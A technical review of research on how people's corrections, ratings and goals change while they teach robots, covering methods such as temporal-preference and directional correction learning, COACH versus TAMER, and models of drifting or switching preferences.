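Legible motion didn't make people significantly better at predicting success or failure. The force people used was at most weakly correlated with the precision of their corrections, with rank correlations from 0.01 to 0.18 across the six combinations. The correlation was significantly lower for the incompetent robot with legible motion (0.01) than for the same robot with predictable motion (0.18).

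### Learning from the moments before a push

If people step in when they lose patience with a robot's motion, the timing of a correction can indicate something about what they want. Wang, Wang and Fitzgerald (2026), in *Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing*, found that timing helped a robot guess the person's goal from the start of a push. Once the person let go, the gripper's position already gave most of that information, and timing added little.

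Wang and Fitzgerald (2026), in *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences*, turn both the person's push and the robot's motion before it into comparisons. They assume only that the person prefers the corrected path to what the robot was about to do, not that the path is the best one or even a particularly good one. Someone who grabs a robot's arm at the last moment may just be steering it somewhere acceptable.

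The method learns a value V for each state of the robot, using two kinds of comparison:

- *After the person steps in*, the corrected path should have a higher value than the rest of the robot's plan. The researchers tried comparing the averages of the two paths, and also comparing them point by point at 30 matching stages.
- *Before the person steps in*, the value should fall at every step, as the motion becomes less acceptable. In another version, the value first rises to a peak and then falls, as when a robot starts well and goes wrong.

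Both kinds of comparison can be uncertain. The model computes the probability that a person prefers a to b as the normal cumulative distribution function at (V(a) − V(b))/σ, which behaves much like the Boltzmann model.

The researchers tested these ideas on 876 corrections from the 2025 experiment. They report 120 participants, although the original paper reports 60. They measured how closely the robot's estimate of the goal matched the correct location, with 0 as a perfect match. In the runs used to choose between versions, point-by-point comparisons scored 0.07, steadily falling values 0.16 and whole-path averages 0.70. Steadily falling values were best for predicting when a person would step in, with an average error of about 0.9 seconds at the best setting.

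A combination of point-by-point comparisons and falling values did well on both tests, while each method alone was weak on one of them. The combination was not significantly better than the stronger method on either test. It worked about as well for people whose corrections it hadn't trained on.

The researchers kept only corrections from the first 90% of the planned motion, to leave enough motion before and after each intervention. People usually corrected the incompetent robot later than that, so the results are weaker evidence of how people correct robots that often fail. The training also used the correct goals, and no robot acted on the learned values.

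The weaker assumption makes the method tolerant of corrections that stop short of the ideal path, but less tolerant of accidental changes. If a person lowers a cup and tilts it by accident, the corrected path still counts as the preferred one, and the robot may learn to favour tilting. Comparing the paths point by point could make this worse, because it assumes that every stage of the correction improved on the plan, even the one where the person's hand slipped. The test tasks didn't examine this, since the model's features described the arm's progress and movement towards a goal, and none were like the angle of a cup.

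### Using only the direction

*Learning from Human Directional Corrections* (Jin, Murphey and colleagues, 2020) discards a different part of the push, its size. Suppose a cup is 10 centimetres too high, and being too low is just as bad as being too high. Any downward correction of less than 20 centimetres will improve the cup's position. When the cup is only 1 centimetre too high, the correction must be smaller than 2 centimetres. People therefore overshoot more easily as the robot gets better, even though "down" is still the right direction.

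Their method assumes only that a correction points towards lower cost:

−∇J · a > 0

Here J is the cost function the person has in mind, ∇J is the direction in which it rises fastest, and a is the correction. Half of all possible directions satisfy this condition, however close the robot is to the desired path.

Each correction rules out some of the possible weights. The robot starts with a region that contains every set of weights it considers possible. It guesses a point near the middle, the centre of the largest ellipsoid that fits inside the region. The correction defines a straight cut through this point, and the robot keeps the side that agrees with the correction. With r weights, each cut removes at least 1/r of the remaining region, so with five weights, ten corrections leave at most 11% of the original region.

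Seventeen people used a keyboard to teach a simulated arm and a simulated quadrotor to get past obstacles. With the arm, they succeeded in 97.65% of rounds using the directional method and 80% using the all-at-once rule described above. Successful rounds with the arm took an average of 3.66 corrections using the directional method and 11.21 using the all-at-once rule. For the quadrotor, the averages were 3.27 and 12.20.

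These results probably favour the directional method more than a test with a real arm would. The other method measured each correction's size by how long a person held down a key, which is a poor substitute for feeling an arm move. The keys also applied fixed combinations of forces, so people couldn't twist the robot by accident as they might by hand.

In the earlier example of the tilted cup, the push lowered the height by 0.3 and raised the tilt by 0.2. If the person cares equally about both, the push was an improvement overall, and the robot correctly learns that the benefit of the lower height outweighs the tilt, without having to conclude that tilting is good. But if the person cares twice as much about tilt, the push made things worse by 0.1, and the cut permanently removes the correct weights. Jin and colleagues let the robot average several corrections before each cut, which helps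 with random slips but not when the person always twists the cup the same way.

Both this method and Wang and Fitzgerald's therefore rely on the push being an improvement overall. Temporal preferences keep the shape and timing of the correction, and a false comparison only makes the right answer less likely rather than ruling it out. Directional corrections require less from the person and come with a proof that the estimate converges, provided the corrections point the right way on average. The two papers used different tasks and measures, so their scores don't show which method works better with real pushes.

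A robot can also use corrections to decide where to search, without copying them. *When, Where, and What to Correct* (2026) describes ARC, a method that learns from people's corrections which combinations of joint movements are useful, then finds the best adjustment within that range by trial and error. ARC succeeded in 12 of 12 attempts at a task with a tray, 7 of 12 with a marker and 8 of 12 with a cup. A robot that imitated the corrections directly succeeded in 3, 5 and 3. The imitating robot could also adjust its joints more freely, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of imitation. A version of the imitating robot restricted to the same range as ARC still made larger adjustments than ARC.

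Like REPaIR, ARC depends on a reliable reward, so it can discard an accidental tilt that makes the task fail, but not one that only goes against the person's preference.

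## Standards that move as the robot improves

A teacher who expects more as the robot improves may criticise a clumsy attempt much like one they praised a few minutes earlier, although neither rating was a mistake.

Huang and colleagues had people rate a robot arm that was trying to put a cup over a small robot. One participant said that at first, "I would tolerate wrong catch actions and allow the robot to explore". Later, when the arm seemed to be catching better, this person gave more negative feedback to push it to catch faster. The arm wasn't learning, because each of the ten attempts was one of five recordings. Any apparent improvement came from the order of the recordings or from the participant's impression.

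The study measured each person's strictness with one number for the whole session, which can't show a change partway through. The formula is also a poor measure of strictness. Possible actions are ranked from 0 (worst) to 1 (best), and the score is the average of two quantities: the mean rank of the actions a person approved of, and one minus the mean rank of those the person disapproved of. Suppose the arm takes each of its five actions equally often. A harsh teacher who approves only of the best action scores (1 + 0.625) / 2, or 0.81. A lenient teacher who disapproves only of the worst scores (0.625 + 1) / 2, which is also 0.81. The score therefore mainly reflects how well people separate better actions from worse ones, rather than how good an action must be for them to approve of it. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that their model leaves out changes within one person.

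### Three dogs on the same path

MacGlashan and colleagues ran a controlled test of whether ratings depend on how the learner has been behaving. People recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk trained a virtual dog to reach a yellow square as fast as possible without stepping on green ones. After every step, they rated the dog on a slider from −50 to 50, with labels ranging from scolding and a mild electric shock to praise and treats, and "do nothing" at zero.

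Each person watched three runs. Only the first two differed from dog to dog. In the last, every dog took the same "alright" route, which avoided the green squares but wasn't the shortest. The table shows how people rated the first step of that last run.

| Condition | First two runs | Mean rating | Median rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Improving | Bad: straight through the green squares | 9.8 | 24 |
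| Steady | Alright: the same safe detour | −18.3 | −23.5 |
| Degrading | Good: the shortest safe route | −10.8 | −18 |

Ratings differed significantly across the three conditions (p < 0.01). The improving dog's ratings differed from the steady dog's and the degrading dog's (p < 0.01 for both), but the latter two sets of ratings didn't differ significantly from each other. The researchers had programmed every step in advance, so people were rating the same move towards the same goal. The difference in ratings contradicts the assumption in TAMER, SABL and policy shaping that a rating depends only on the action and the situation.

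The evidence that people *praised* the improving dog is weaker. A one-sided test gave p < 0.05, but a two-sided test would give about 0.09. The mean is also far below the median, so some people must have punished the step quite severely despite the improvement.

The experiment also doesn't show what people were comparing the step with. They may have compared it with how the dog usually behaved, or they may just have rated it higher or lower than they had rated a moment before. *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a framework for classifying feedback, lists the learner's current policy and the teacher's previous ratings as separate influences. In the dog experiment, the two changed together. The researchers had also told participants beforehand that their dog was "bad", "alright" or "good", which alone could have set expectations.

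### Better than usual

MacGlashan and colleagues proposed that people's ratings resemble the *advantage function*:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

Q(s, a) is the total future reward expected if the robot takes action a in state s and then follows its current policy. V(s) is the total expected if the robot follows its current policy from state s onward, so it is the average of the Q values, weighted by how often the robot chooses each action. The advantage is how much better an action is than the robot's average behavior in that state.

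TAMER instead treats a rating roughly as an action's value under a fixed, ideal policy (*Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*, 2021).

Suppose a robot arm near a button can hover, drift towards the button or press it, and that these actions have Q values of 0, 4 and 10. To keep the values fixed, assume that the arm already behaves perfectly in every other state. As it learns, only its choices here change:

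| Stage | Hovers / drifts / presses | V | A(hover) | A(drift) | A(press) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beginner | 90% / 5% / 5% | 0.7 | −0.7 | +3.3 | +9.3 |
| Intermediate | 10% / 60% / 30% | 5.4 | −5.4 | −1.4 | +4.6 |
| Skilled | 2% / 3% / 95% | 9.62 | −9.62 | −5.62 | +0.38 |

In an example where a robot arm can hover, drift or press, pressing is always best and drifting always has a value of 4. A teacher who follows the advantage function compares an action's value with V, the value expected from the robot's current behavior. This teacher praises drifting while the arm mostly hovers, because V is then below 4, and criticizes it once V rises above 4. A teacher can therefore reward an imperfect action while it is an improvement, then discourage it when the robot is ready for something better.

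Praise for pressing shrinks from 9.3 to 0.38 because the arm has less and less room to improve. A teacher can therefore phase out praise without announcing that training is over. The size of the rating also indicates what to learn first, since a beginner gets nearly three times as much praise for pressing as for drifting. Behaviour analysts teach people to use all three patterns (diminishing praise, graded praise and praise for improvement) when training others.

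The dog experiment only partly fits this model. As the model predicts, the improving dog received a positive rating and the degrading dog a negative one. But the steady dog did exactly what it usually did, so its advantage was about zero and its rating should have been too. Its mean rating was −18.3, significantly below zero (p < 0.01). Perhaps people compared the dog partly with its past and partly with the shortest route, or became impatient because it had ignored two runs of feedback. The experiment is stronger evidence that ratings depend on the learner's past behaviour than that they equal the advantage.

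### How COACH updates a policy

Many reinforcement learning programs have two parts: an *actor*, which is the policy, and a *critic*, which estimates whether each action turned out better or worse than expected. In COACH, short for Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans, the person takes the critic's place. The program works as follows:

1. The robot chooses an action according to its policy.
2. The teacher gives a rating, f. To allow for reaction time, the program matches it to the action the robot took a fixed number of steps earlier.
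3. The program calculates how to change the policy's parameters, θ, to make that action more likely, and divides the result by the action's current probability: g = ∇π(s, a) / π(s, a). Without the division, actions the robot already takes often would get extra weight simply because they come up more.
4. It adds g to a fading total of the same calculation for earlier actions: e ← λe + g. The number λ, between 0 and 1, sets how far back a rating reaches.
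5. It updates the policy: θ ← θ + αfe, where α is the step size.

In the button example, suppose the beginner arm drifts and gets its +3.3. Suppose also that the policy gives each action a score and chooses it with probability proportional to the exponential of that score. With a step size of 0.1 and λ = 0, the chance of drifting rises from 5% to about 8.7%, and the chance of hovering falls from 90% to 85%. If the teacher says nothing, f is zero and the policy stays the same, so the robot keeps a good habit when the praise stops.

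MacGlashan and colleagues showed that COACH converges to a *local* optimum, a policy that no small change would improve, if the average rating of each action satisfies:

E[f] = Q(s, a) − v(s)

Here v(s) can be any number that doesn't depend on the action, and setting it to V(s) gives the advantage. Suppose a teacher takes 5 points off every rating. The beginner arm then gets −1.7 for drifting, so each drift makes drifting less likely. But the arm hovers 18 times as often as it drifts, and the harsher ratings for hovering push it towards the other two actions. On average, the effects of the deduction cancel exactly, although learning becomes more erratic. COACH can therefore tolerate a teacher who becomes stricter about every action in a state by the same amount, whether because the robot has improved or the teacher is in a bad mood.

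This protection depends on having a numerical scale. With only "good" and "bad" buttons, a teacher can't take a few points off every rating. Becoming stricter turns some approvals into disapprovals and leaves the others unchanged, so the shift isn't the same for every action. The teacher also can't show with these buttons that pressing is a much bigger improvement than drifting. The convergence result doesn't cover these cases.

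Designers often *discount* future rewards. With a discount factor of 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for 35% of its value. Shah, Halpern and colleagues (2021), in *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace*, found that the original COACH can settle on behaviour that gives too much weight to distant rewards, because it weights ratings at the first and tenth steps equally. Their version, E-COACH, shrinks each update by the appropriate discount. They proved that it converges when people rate actions by their immediate reward, by whether they match a target policy, or by their advantage. They assumed that the teacher applies one of these schemes consistently.

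### A robot that didn't forget

MacGlashan and colleagues first compared COACH with TAMER in a simulated grid, running each combination of learner and feedback 99 times. When the simulated teacher's ratings equalled the advantage, COACH learned best, and 29% of TAMER runs did not improve in 100 attempts. When the ratings followed a fixed standard, TAMER did slightly better. Unlike the usual version, the TAMER in this test added up the ratings for each action without first subtracting its prediction, so its failures may not fully apply to that version.

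They then used COACH on a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot that chose a new action every 33 milliseconds. The robot learned five behaviours involving a pink ball and a cylinder, each in under two minutes. TAMER learned the three simpler ones, such as following the ball, but failed at the two that combined skills. In one of these, the teacher trained the robot to follow the ball, then used the ball to lure it to the cylinder.

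TAMER's failures came partly from forgetting, which the researchers reproduced in a simple test. They gave the robot many quick rewards for staying still when it saw the ball, then trained it to move forward when it saw the cylinder. When both objects were present, it correctly stayed still, but after they rewarded it once for this, it started moving. The one reward was less than TAMER had predicted, so its estimate for staying still fell below its estimate for moving forward. Diminishing praise can therefore make TAMER less likely to repeat a correct action, whereas any praise makes COACH more likely to repeat it.

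The teacher, one of the researchers, deliberately used diminishing and graded praise. The demonstration shows that COACH can learn quickly from someone who teaches this way, but it doesn't show that most people would teach this way.

### Guessing what the robot has learned

To give ratings equal to the advantage, a teacher would need to know the robot's policy. People have to estimate it from what the robot does, and their estimates can be badly wrong. *Bridging Teacher Expectations and Robot Learning via Coupling Dynamics* (Dallas, Dallas and Louie, 2026) reviewed 20 studies of people teaching robots. In three of them, the robot wasn't learning from its teacher, but its gaze and scripted responses made it look as if it were. People responded by exaggerating their demonstrations and adjusting their timing. A robot may also be learning all the time without its teacher noticing until the change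 becomes large.

If the arm near the button has reached the intermediate stage but the teacher still thinks of it as a beginner, the teacher will rate drifting +3.3, although the real advantage of drifting is now −1.4. COACH can tolerate this error when ratings are numerical, because the teacher has misjudged only V, and by the same amount for every action. But if the teacher can only press "good" or "bad", they will press "good" for a habit the robot should be giving up.

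Arumugam, Lee and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, tried to make a learner's behavior easier for people to judge. Their version of COACH, which uses a neural network, learned tasks in the video game Minecraft from 10 to 15 minutes of feedback. It always takes the action with the highest current probability, because people find a random mixture hard to judge. However, it also stores ratings of −1 or +1 and reuses them later, when the teacher's standard may have changed. To compensate, the program multiplies each old update by the action's current probability divided by its probability when the rating was given. If the arm received a +1 for drifting as a beginner, and the probability of drifting has since fallen from 0.05 to 0.03, that rating keeps 60% of its weight even though the teacher would now say "bad" to the skilled arm.

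People may also need time to judge a robot whose ability never changes. In Wang and colleagues' experiment with coloured shapes, participants missed more of the robot's failures in the first half of the session than in the second (p = 0.0095). They could have been learning what to expect from the robot or getting better at supervising it.

### Tired, bored or harder to please

Many changes in feedback are unrelated to the robot's improvement. People's ratings can shift even when the robot's behaviour is identical, as the third section described. If feedback followed an advantage function, ratings would not shift this way unless people were still working out how the robot behaves. The table compares the feedback to expect from an idealized teacher of each kind.

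| Situation | Advantage | Tiredness or boredom | Inconsistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| The robot usually gets the action right | Praise shrinks | All feedback becomes rarer or more careless | Ratings vary both ways |
| An improved robot makes an old mistake | Criticism grows | Criticism becomes rarer too | Ratings vary both ways |
| The robot stops improving | Ratings settle | The decline continues | Ratings vary both ways |
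| The robot gets worse again | Praise for modest actions returns | Feedback doesn't recover | Ratings vary both ways |

Several early studies found that people gave less feedback as training went on. MacGlashan and colleagues note that either tiredness or diminishing praise could explain this, so they tested whether ratings changed from positive to negative. Teachers may also be tired and demanding at once, so a single session may not fit just one explanation.

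Feedback doesn't always taper off, either. In *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers*, Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal had 18 people teach a simulated robot to bake a cake by sending it positive and negative messages. They expected people to send fewer messages over time, but the number per action rose over the first three quarters of training. In interviews, people said they gave more feedback because they realised it was helping, even when the robot didn't respond immediately. Many also tried attaching messages to particular objects, which had no effect, and stopped when it seemed to make no difference. These teachers were adapting to how they thought the robot learned, whereas the advantage function describes adaptation to how well it performs.

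In *How humans teach agents*, Knox, Glass and colleagues tested whether people would give more feedback to a learner that started performing worse. Participants taught a TAMER program to play Tetris. For one group, the program chose worse moves whenever the teacher's feedback became less frequent. For another, it chose worse moves on a schedule taken from someone else's session, and for a third it always made what it calculated to be the best move. The amount of feedback didn't differ significantly between the groups. Among the 36 people the researchers counted as successful teachers, those whose program responded to their feedback rate gave slightly more feedback than those whose program always tried to play its best, but the difference was only marginally significant (p < 0.1). This is a weak test of the advantage model because it measures how often people gave feedback, not whether they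 praised or criticised a particular move.

A clearer problem for the model is that people give too much positive feedback. The advantages of a robot's actions, weighted by how often it takes them, always add up to zero. For the beginner arm, 90% of −0.7 cancels 5% of 3.3 plus 5% of 9.3. But in both of Knox and colleagues' Tetris experiments, people gave more positive feedback than negative in total. In the cake study, 69.8% of messages were positive on average, and most people favoured positive messages even in the first quarter, well before the robot was behaving correctly. A teacher whose estimate lags behind an improving robot would be somewhat too generous, but that can't easily explain generosity towards a robot that has barely improved. Some teachers in the cake study said they thought the robot would learn better from encouragement.

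Newer work has added little direct evidence. Ji and Chen suggested in 2025 that people reward exploration early on and penalize it later. To check, they plotted recorded behaviour so that similar clips sat close together, and coloured each clip by its rating. Similar clips often had very different ratings, but the plot doesn't show when people gave them, so a steadily rising standard would look the same as plain inconsistency. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a review, still cites the 2017 work by MacGlashan and colleagues for the claim that feedback depends on the learner's policy.

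### When people stop rating and start instructing

A robot's performance also affects what kind of feedback people choose to give. In *On the Effect of Robot Errors on Human Teaching Dynamics*, Huang, Sheidlower and colleagues (2024) showed people six videos, each about 20 seconds long, of a robot arm making a salad. In two videos, the arm added an ingredient correctly. In the other four, it missed a cup, poured from an empty one, spilled onions or added dishwasher pods.

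In one version of the study, 32 people could either rate part of the video as good or bad, or give an instruction such as "move to left". They tended to rate successes and give instructions for errors (p < 0.001). When the arm made an error, they also marked shorter parts of the video and spent more time on their feedback (p < 0.001 for both). The more severe they thought the error was, the shorter the part they marked and the longer they took, but the correlations were modest (−0.287 and 0.141).

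Another 30 people typed free-form feedback. They wrote more about errors than about successes (p < 0.001) and marked somewhat shorter parts of the video (p = 0.043), but didn't take significantly longer (p = 0.672). So a change in teaching time may depend as much on the interface as on the robot.

The error with the dishwasher pods was an exception. People judged it the worst error, but responded with "bad" more often than they did to the other errors. One participant explained that "it is not about movements, more like not knowing a concept", and that a series of instructions would be a poor way to teach the concept.

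Participants watched recorded videos in varied orders, so this study tested reactions to individual errors rather than to a robot's progress. A teacher with a fixed standard could respond in the same way. The results still matter for a robot that learns only from ratings, because if people switch to instructions whenever it makes a mistake, it will receive ratings mainly for its successes. As the robot improves and people instruct less, ratings will make up a larger share of their feedback, even if their standards stay the same.

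Recordings may be a reasonable substitute for live teaching in some respects. In their other Tetris experiment, Knox and colleagues told some people that they were teaching the program and others that they were critiquing a recording. The two groups gave about the same amount of feedback, and programs trained on either group's feedback performed about equally well. But the program was actually learning while both groups watched, so the experiment doesn't show how people respond to a robot that never improves.

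Some people who typed their feedback to the salad-making arm also encouraged it after a failure. When it missed the cup of tomatoes, one person wrote, "you'll get it next time". A program that scored the message by its tone would record it as praise for the miss.

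## Teachers who change the goal during teaching

Nobody seems to have measured how often people change the goal, rather than the standard, while teaching a robot. Researchers have good measurements of people redefining categories while labeling web pages, but in robot studies they have mostly simulated, scripted or assumed changes of goal.

### Four causes

Suppose someone is teaching a household robot to unload the dishwasher and hand them things. They could change the goal for at least four reasons.

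| Cause | Example | Evidence that would identify it |
|---|---|---|
| Discovery | They see a slow handover for the first time and realise they prefer it | The change follows a new kind of example and lasts; people who see only familiar examples don't change |
| Tiring of a behaviour | The robot's little tune was funny at first and is now annoying | Approval falls with each repetition of the tune and recovers after a break |
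| New circumstances | They hurt their wrist and want lower handovers | The change coincides with an outside event and reverses when the event is over |
| Settling for less | The robot keeps dropping glasses, so they teach it to handle only plates | They return to the original goal when they see that the robot can manage it |

All four causes can appear in a log of ratings as approval followed by disapproval, so the log alone isn't enough to tell them apart. An experimenter would have to control what teachers see, how often they see it and what the robot seems able to do.

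How a robot should respond to a changed goal also depends on why the teacher changed it. If the teacher has discovered a preference for slow handovers, the robot should probably forget the earlier goal of fast ones. But a teacher who settled for having only the plates unloaded still wants the glasses unloaded, and would be glad if a later version of the robot remembered that.

New circumstances matter most for robots that care for people. Benali and Caleb-Solly (2024), in *The Dilemma of Decision-Making in the Real World*, point out that illness or a long-term condition can cause fatigue or memory problems, which may change how a person wants a task done. This is plausible, but the paper presents it as a design consideration and gives no data on how often it happens.

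People can also change what they do without changing what they want, because they are still learning how the task works. *Accounting for Human Learning When Inferring Human Preferences* (Giles and Chan, 2020) models a person who learns while demonstrating a task. In some small examples, a program could infer more about the person's preferences from watching them learn than from watching someone who knew the task but made random errors. One possible reason is that a learner tries several options before settling on one, which shows that they have compared them. Giles and Chan also found that a program with the wrong model of the person could infer their preferences poorly.

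### Cobot and its regulars

Cobot was a program, not a robot, that took part in LambdaMOO, a text-based online world where people chatted and typed actions such as hugging one another. Isbell, Shelton and colleagues describe in *Cobot* how it learned from the people there over five months in 2000.

Every few minutes, Cobot chose one of nine actions, such as bringing up sports, introducing two users or staying silent. It could also start a "roll call", a local word game in which someone announces that they are tired of something and everyone who agrees joins in. Users could reward or punish Cobot with typed commands, and playful gestures such as hugs and spanks counted as weaker feedback. Cobot learned a separate policy for each user and mixed the policies of whoever was in the room.

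It took 63,123 of these actions and received 3,171 rewards and punishments from 254 users, or about one for every 20 actions. Most users soon lost interest, with 218 giving feedback 20 times or fewer. One user, whom the researchers call User M, gave feedback 594 times.

Isbell and colleagues warned that users might reward Cobot inconsistently even if their preferences were fixed, and that their preferences might also change as they became bored or irritated. Some of the inconsistency came from the set-up. If someone rewarded Cobot for replying to a user, the program credited the reward to the last action Cobot had started itself.

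Cobot's average reward fell over the five months. The researchers offered two explanations other than the usual one, that the learner was getting worse. Users valued novelty, so something they enjoyed at first could later irritate them. Users also stopped rewarding Cobot once it was doing what they wanted.

The researchers base the first explanation on their own experience of the community, and they admit that the effect is "difficult to quantify". For the second, they have logs from two dedicated trainers. Cobot learned to choose roll calls 99% of the time for User M and comments on the mood of the room 38% of the time for User S, compared with 11% for each action if it had chosen at random. Both users gave less feedback over time, even though Cobot was adapting to them.

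The logs therefore don't show that either of them changed their mind. Across all users, total feedback, including both rewards and punishments, also fell. If people had simply come to dislike Cobot actions they used to like, punishments would have replaced rewards and the total would have stayed about the same. Much of the fall in average reward could be due to people giving less feedback.

A later paper, *Cobot in LambdaMOO* (Isbell, Kearns and colleagues, 2006), has some data on novelty from before Cobot began learning from rewards. When Cobot started answering questions about who talked to whom, people's interactions with it rose from about 3 to more than 50 per 1,000 events in the room. Interest sometimes levelled off after a new feature, but it stayed higher than before. These figures measure attention, and people can also pay a lot of attention to something that annoys them.

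User O seemed to dislike roll calls especially when there had been several in a row or when Cobot kept repeating the same one. Cobot kept track of recent roll calls, so it could represent this taste as a fixed rule, roughly "no repeats". Without that record, User O would have seemed to keep changing their mind. User P would follow Cobot to its home room, where it was usually alone, and train it there. User P appeared to want different things from Cobot in that room than elsewhere. So whether a goal has changed depends partly on what the learner keeps track of. The researchers inferred these preferences from the weights Cobot had learned, which is weaker evidence than testing the users directly.

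### Categories that change during labelling

People who label data for machine learning often discover what they mean by a category only after they start labeling. Someone sorting web pages into "cat" and "not cat" will eventually have to decide whether a page about lions counts, or one selling cat posters. Kulesza, Amershi and colleagues (2014), in *Structured Labeling for Facilitating Concept Evolution in Machine Learning*, call this *concept evolution*. It differs from a shift of standard because the person changes what the category includes, rather than just how good an example must be.

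Amershi gives the main figures in a later talk, *Better Machine Learning Through Data* (2016). Nine machine learning experts labelled the same 200 pages twice, four weeks apart. On average, they gave 81.7% of the pages the same label both times. The labels changed significantly for six of the nine.

That last result comes from a chi-square test of symmetry, which checks whether changes in one direction outnumber changes in the other by more than independent slips would explain. A person who is 81.7% consistent changes about 37 of 200 labels. With two possible labels, a split of 19 to 18 between the two directions would look like random slips, while a split of 25 to 12 would be significant.

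This is good evidence that most of the experts' criteria had changed, but it doesn't show why. Someone who decided that lions count as cats and someone who became more generous about borderline pages would both add "yes" labels. The test would also miss a person who added lions and dropped an equal number of cat posters. After four weeks, some people may have forgotten an arbitrary decision and made the opposite one without really changing their minds.

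*Structured labelling* is meant to help with this. Within each category, people can create groups, give them tags such as "lions" or "cat posters", and move, merge or split them later. If they decide that lions count after all, they can move the whole group instead of finding and relabelling each page. The tags also help them remember what they decided before. An assisted version recommends a group for each new page and shows similar pages.

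People revised more labels and labelled more consistently with these tools than with ordinary labelling (p < 0.04 for both), and they preferred the new tools. More revisions are a good sign here because people were updating old labels to match their current idea of the category.

A person teaching a robot from recorded clips could do something similar, for example by putting all the "fast but noisy" handovers in one group until they know how they feel about noise. This would be harder in live teaching, because a robot that learns from each rating immediately will already have changed its behaviour by the time the teacher reconsiders. Its program would need a way to undo the effect of old ratings.

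### Changes of goal in robot studies

Of the robot studies, *Contrastive Learning from Exploratory Actions* (Dennler, Nikolaidis and Matarić, 2025) left the most room for spontaneous changes of mind. Twenty-five people customised Kuri, a small robot that helped them find lost items. They chose from more than 8,000 videos, sounds and head movements to signal, for instance, that the robot was searching. The researchers describe this as *exploratory search*, in which people don't know exactly what they want at the start and find out by trying things.

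Participants could explore freely and stop when they were satisfied, and nobody told them to change their minds. The researchers used the options each person opened or ignored to learn which features of the robot's behaviour mattered to people, but they didn't report how often anyone reversed an earlier preference. Their model also gives each person a single, fixed reward function, so it can't represent a change of goal.

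Experimenters can instead tell people when to change goals. In an experiment from the thesis *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy* (2022), 24 people ranked flights of a simulated lunar lander, six at a time. Before each ranking, they were randomly given one of two goals for the lander, landing softly or staying in the air as long as possible. The program received the rankings without the goals and had to learn two sets of reward weights from them. When it selected informative flights, it predicted people's rankings as well after 9 or 10 questions as it did after 15 questions with random flights.

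The thesis also simulated pairs of teachers with different goals. A program that assumed a single goal typically got no closer to the right weights as it received more rankings, while one that allowed for two goals improved steadily. These results show that a program can learn separate goals when people switch on instruction, but not how often people switch on their own. The lander experiment also differed from an ordinary change of mind because each goal was drawn independently of the last.

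In *I've Changed My Mind*, Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues (2025) studied a robot that took turns with a person to cook one of 30 recipes and had to work out which one from the person's actions. The person was collaborating with the robot rather than teaching it, but a robot that learns from ratings also has to decide how much of the old evidence still counts after a change of goal. If someone switches from a salad to a stew, the chopped vegetables are still useful. Similarly, a "bad" for hitting the wall remains valid after almost any change of goal, but a "good" for moving towards the left-hand button may not.

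When the person's actions no longer fit any recipe, the robot ignores some of the past ones, starting with those that appear in the fewest recipes, until the rest could all belong to one recipe. It then adds the person's latest action. It keeps up to three such sets of actions, because more than one could be right. Next, it chooses actions that would help with many of the remaining recipes. Because no action can be repeated, this leaves the person with the more distinctive steps, which reveal what they are making.

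Simulated people tested the method by switching recipes once, at a random point, for all 870 ordered pairs of different recipes. In one version, they also made mistakes on 10% of their steps. With this method, the robot identified the new recipe sooner and the cooking took fewer extra steps than with an earlier method that relied on a short history of actions.

In the test on a physical robot, the only human partner was one of the researchers, who began a berry smoothie and then, as planned, switched to a fruit parfait by putting yogurt in a glass instead of the blender. The robot soon adapted and fetched oatmeal, while the earlier method struggled until the final step. This single scripted switch shows that the method can run on a real robot, but not whether people change their minds in such a clear-cut way.

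Ghose and colleagues also describe earlier robots designed to steer people towards safer or more precise goals. They object that this works only if people are unsure what they want and open to influence. When it works, the robot helps cause the change in the person's goal, much as a clumsy robot may lead its teacher to settle for plates.

### Weights that drift and weights that react

For a robot like the arm that learned from pushes, which scores trajectories by weighted features, a change in the teacher's goal is a change in the weights, w. The robot's program needs an assumption about how w changes over time.

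The simplest assumption is that the weights drift at random:

w(t + 1) = w(t) + random change

This makes old feedback gradually less relevant. Suppose each rating measures one weight with an error variance of 1, and the weight drifts with a variance of 0.1 between ratings. After many ratings, the newest rating contributes 27% of the best estimate, and the one ten ratings earlier contributes only about 1%. The estimate never becomes more precise than an average of about four ratings of a fixed weight, whereas without drift all the ratings would count equally and the estimate would keep getting more precise.

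*Inferring Non-Stationary Human Preferences for Human-Agent Teams* (Hughes, Agarwal and colleagues, 2020) allows for both gradual drift and sudden switches in a person's preferences. The program infers the person's preference weights from short windows of observed behaviour and updates its estimate after each window. A large difference between successive estimates suggests a switch. In a simulated environment, the method tracked changing weights and improved a robot's teamwork, but the researchers assumed that preferences change in these two ways.

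*Active Learning of Reward Dynamics from Hierarchical Queries* (2019) starts from a different idea: people's preferences change in response to what happens around them. The 2022 thesis gives the example of a calm driver who becomes aggressive after another car cuts in. The driver has two or more *modes*, each with its own weights, and the last trajectory affects which mode comes next. Let U(m, ξ) be how well off the person thinks they would have been in mode m during trajectory ξ. Then:

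P(next mode is n, given current mode m) = G(m, n) exp(U(n, ξ)) / (sum of G(m, k) exp(U(k, ξ)) over all modes k)

The designer sets G, which specifies how easily people move between modes in general. If G allows only moves between neighbouring modes, a defensive driver has to become neutral before becoming aggressive. If G allows no moves, the person stays in their initial mode.

To see how this differs from drift, return to the arm that presses a button, and suppose its teacher has a "quick" mode and a "gentle" mode. G treats all moves between them as equally likely. After the arm slams into the button, U is 2 points higher for "gentle", so the teacher will be in that mode with probability 0.88. After a painfully slow press, U is 1 point higher for "quick", which then has a probability of 0.73. Now the teacher has to choose between a quick press and a gentle one. If each mode favours its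 own kind of press by 2 points, the Boltzmann model gives these results:

- After the slam, the teacher chooses the quick press 21% of the time.
- After the slow press, the teacher chooses the quick press 68% of the time.

If the weights drift randomly, the press the teacher has just seen should not affect the next answer. An experimenter could therefore tell the two models apart by asking for the same comparison many times, after slams and slow presses in random order. The weights are reacting if the answers depend on the preceding press, and drifting if they depend on how long the session has lasted, though the teacher getting tired could also explain the second result.

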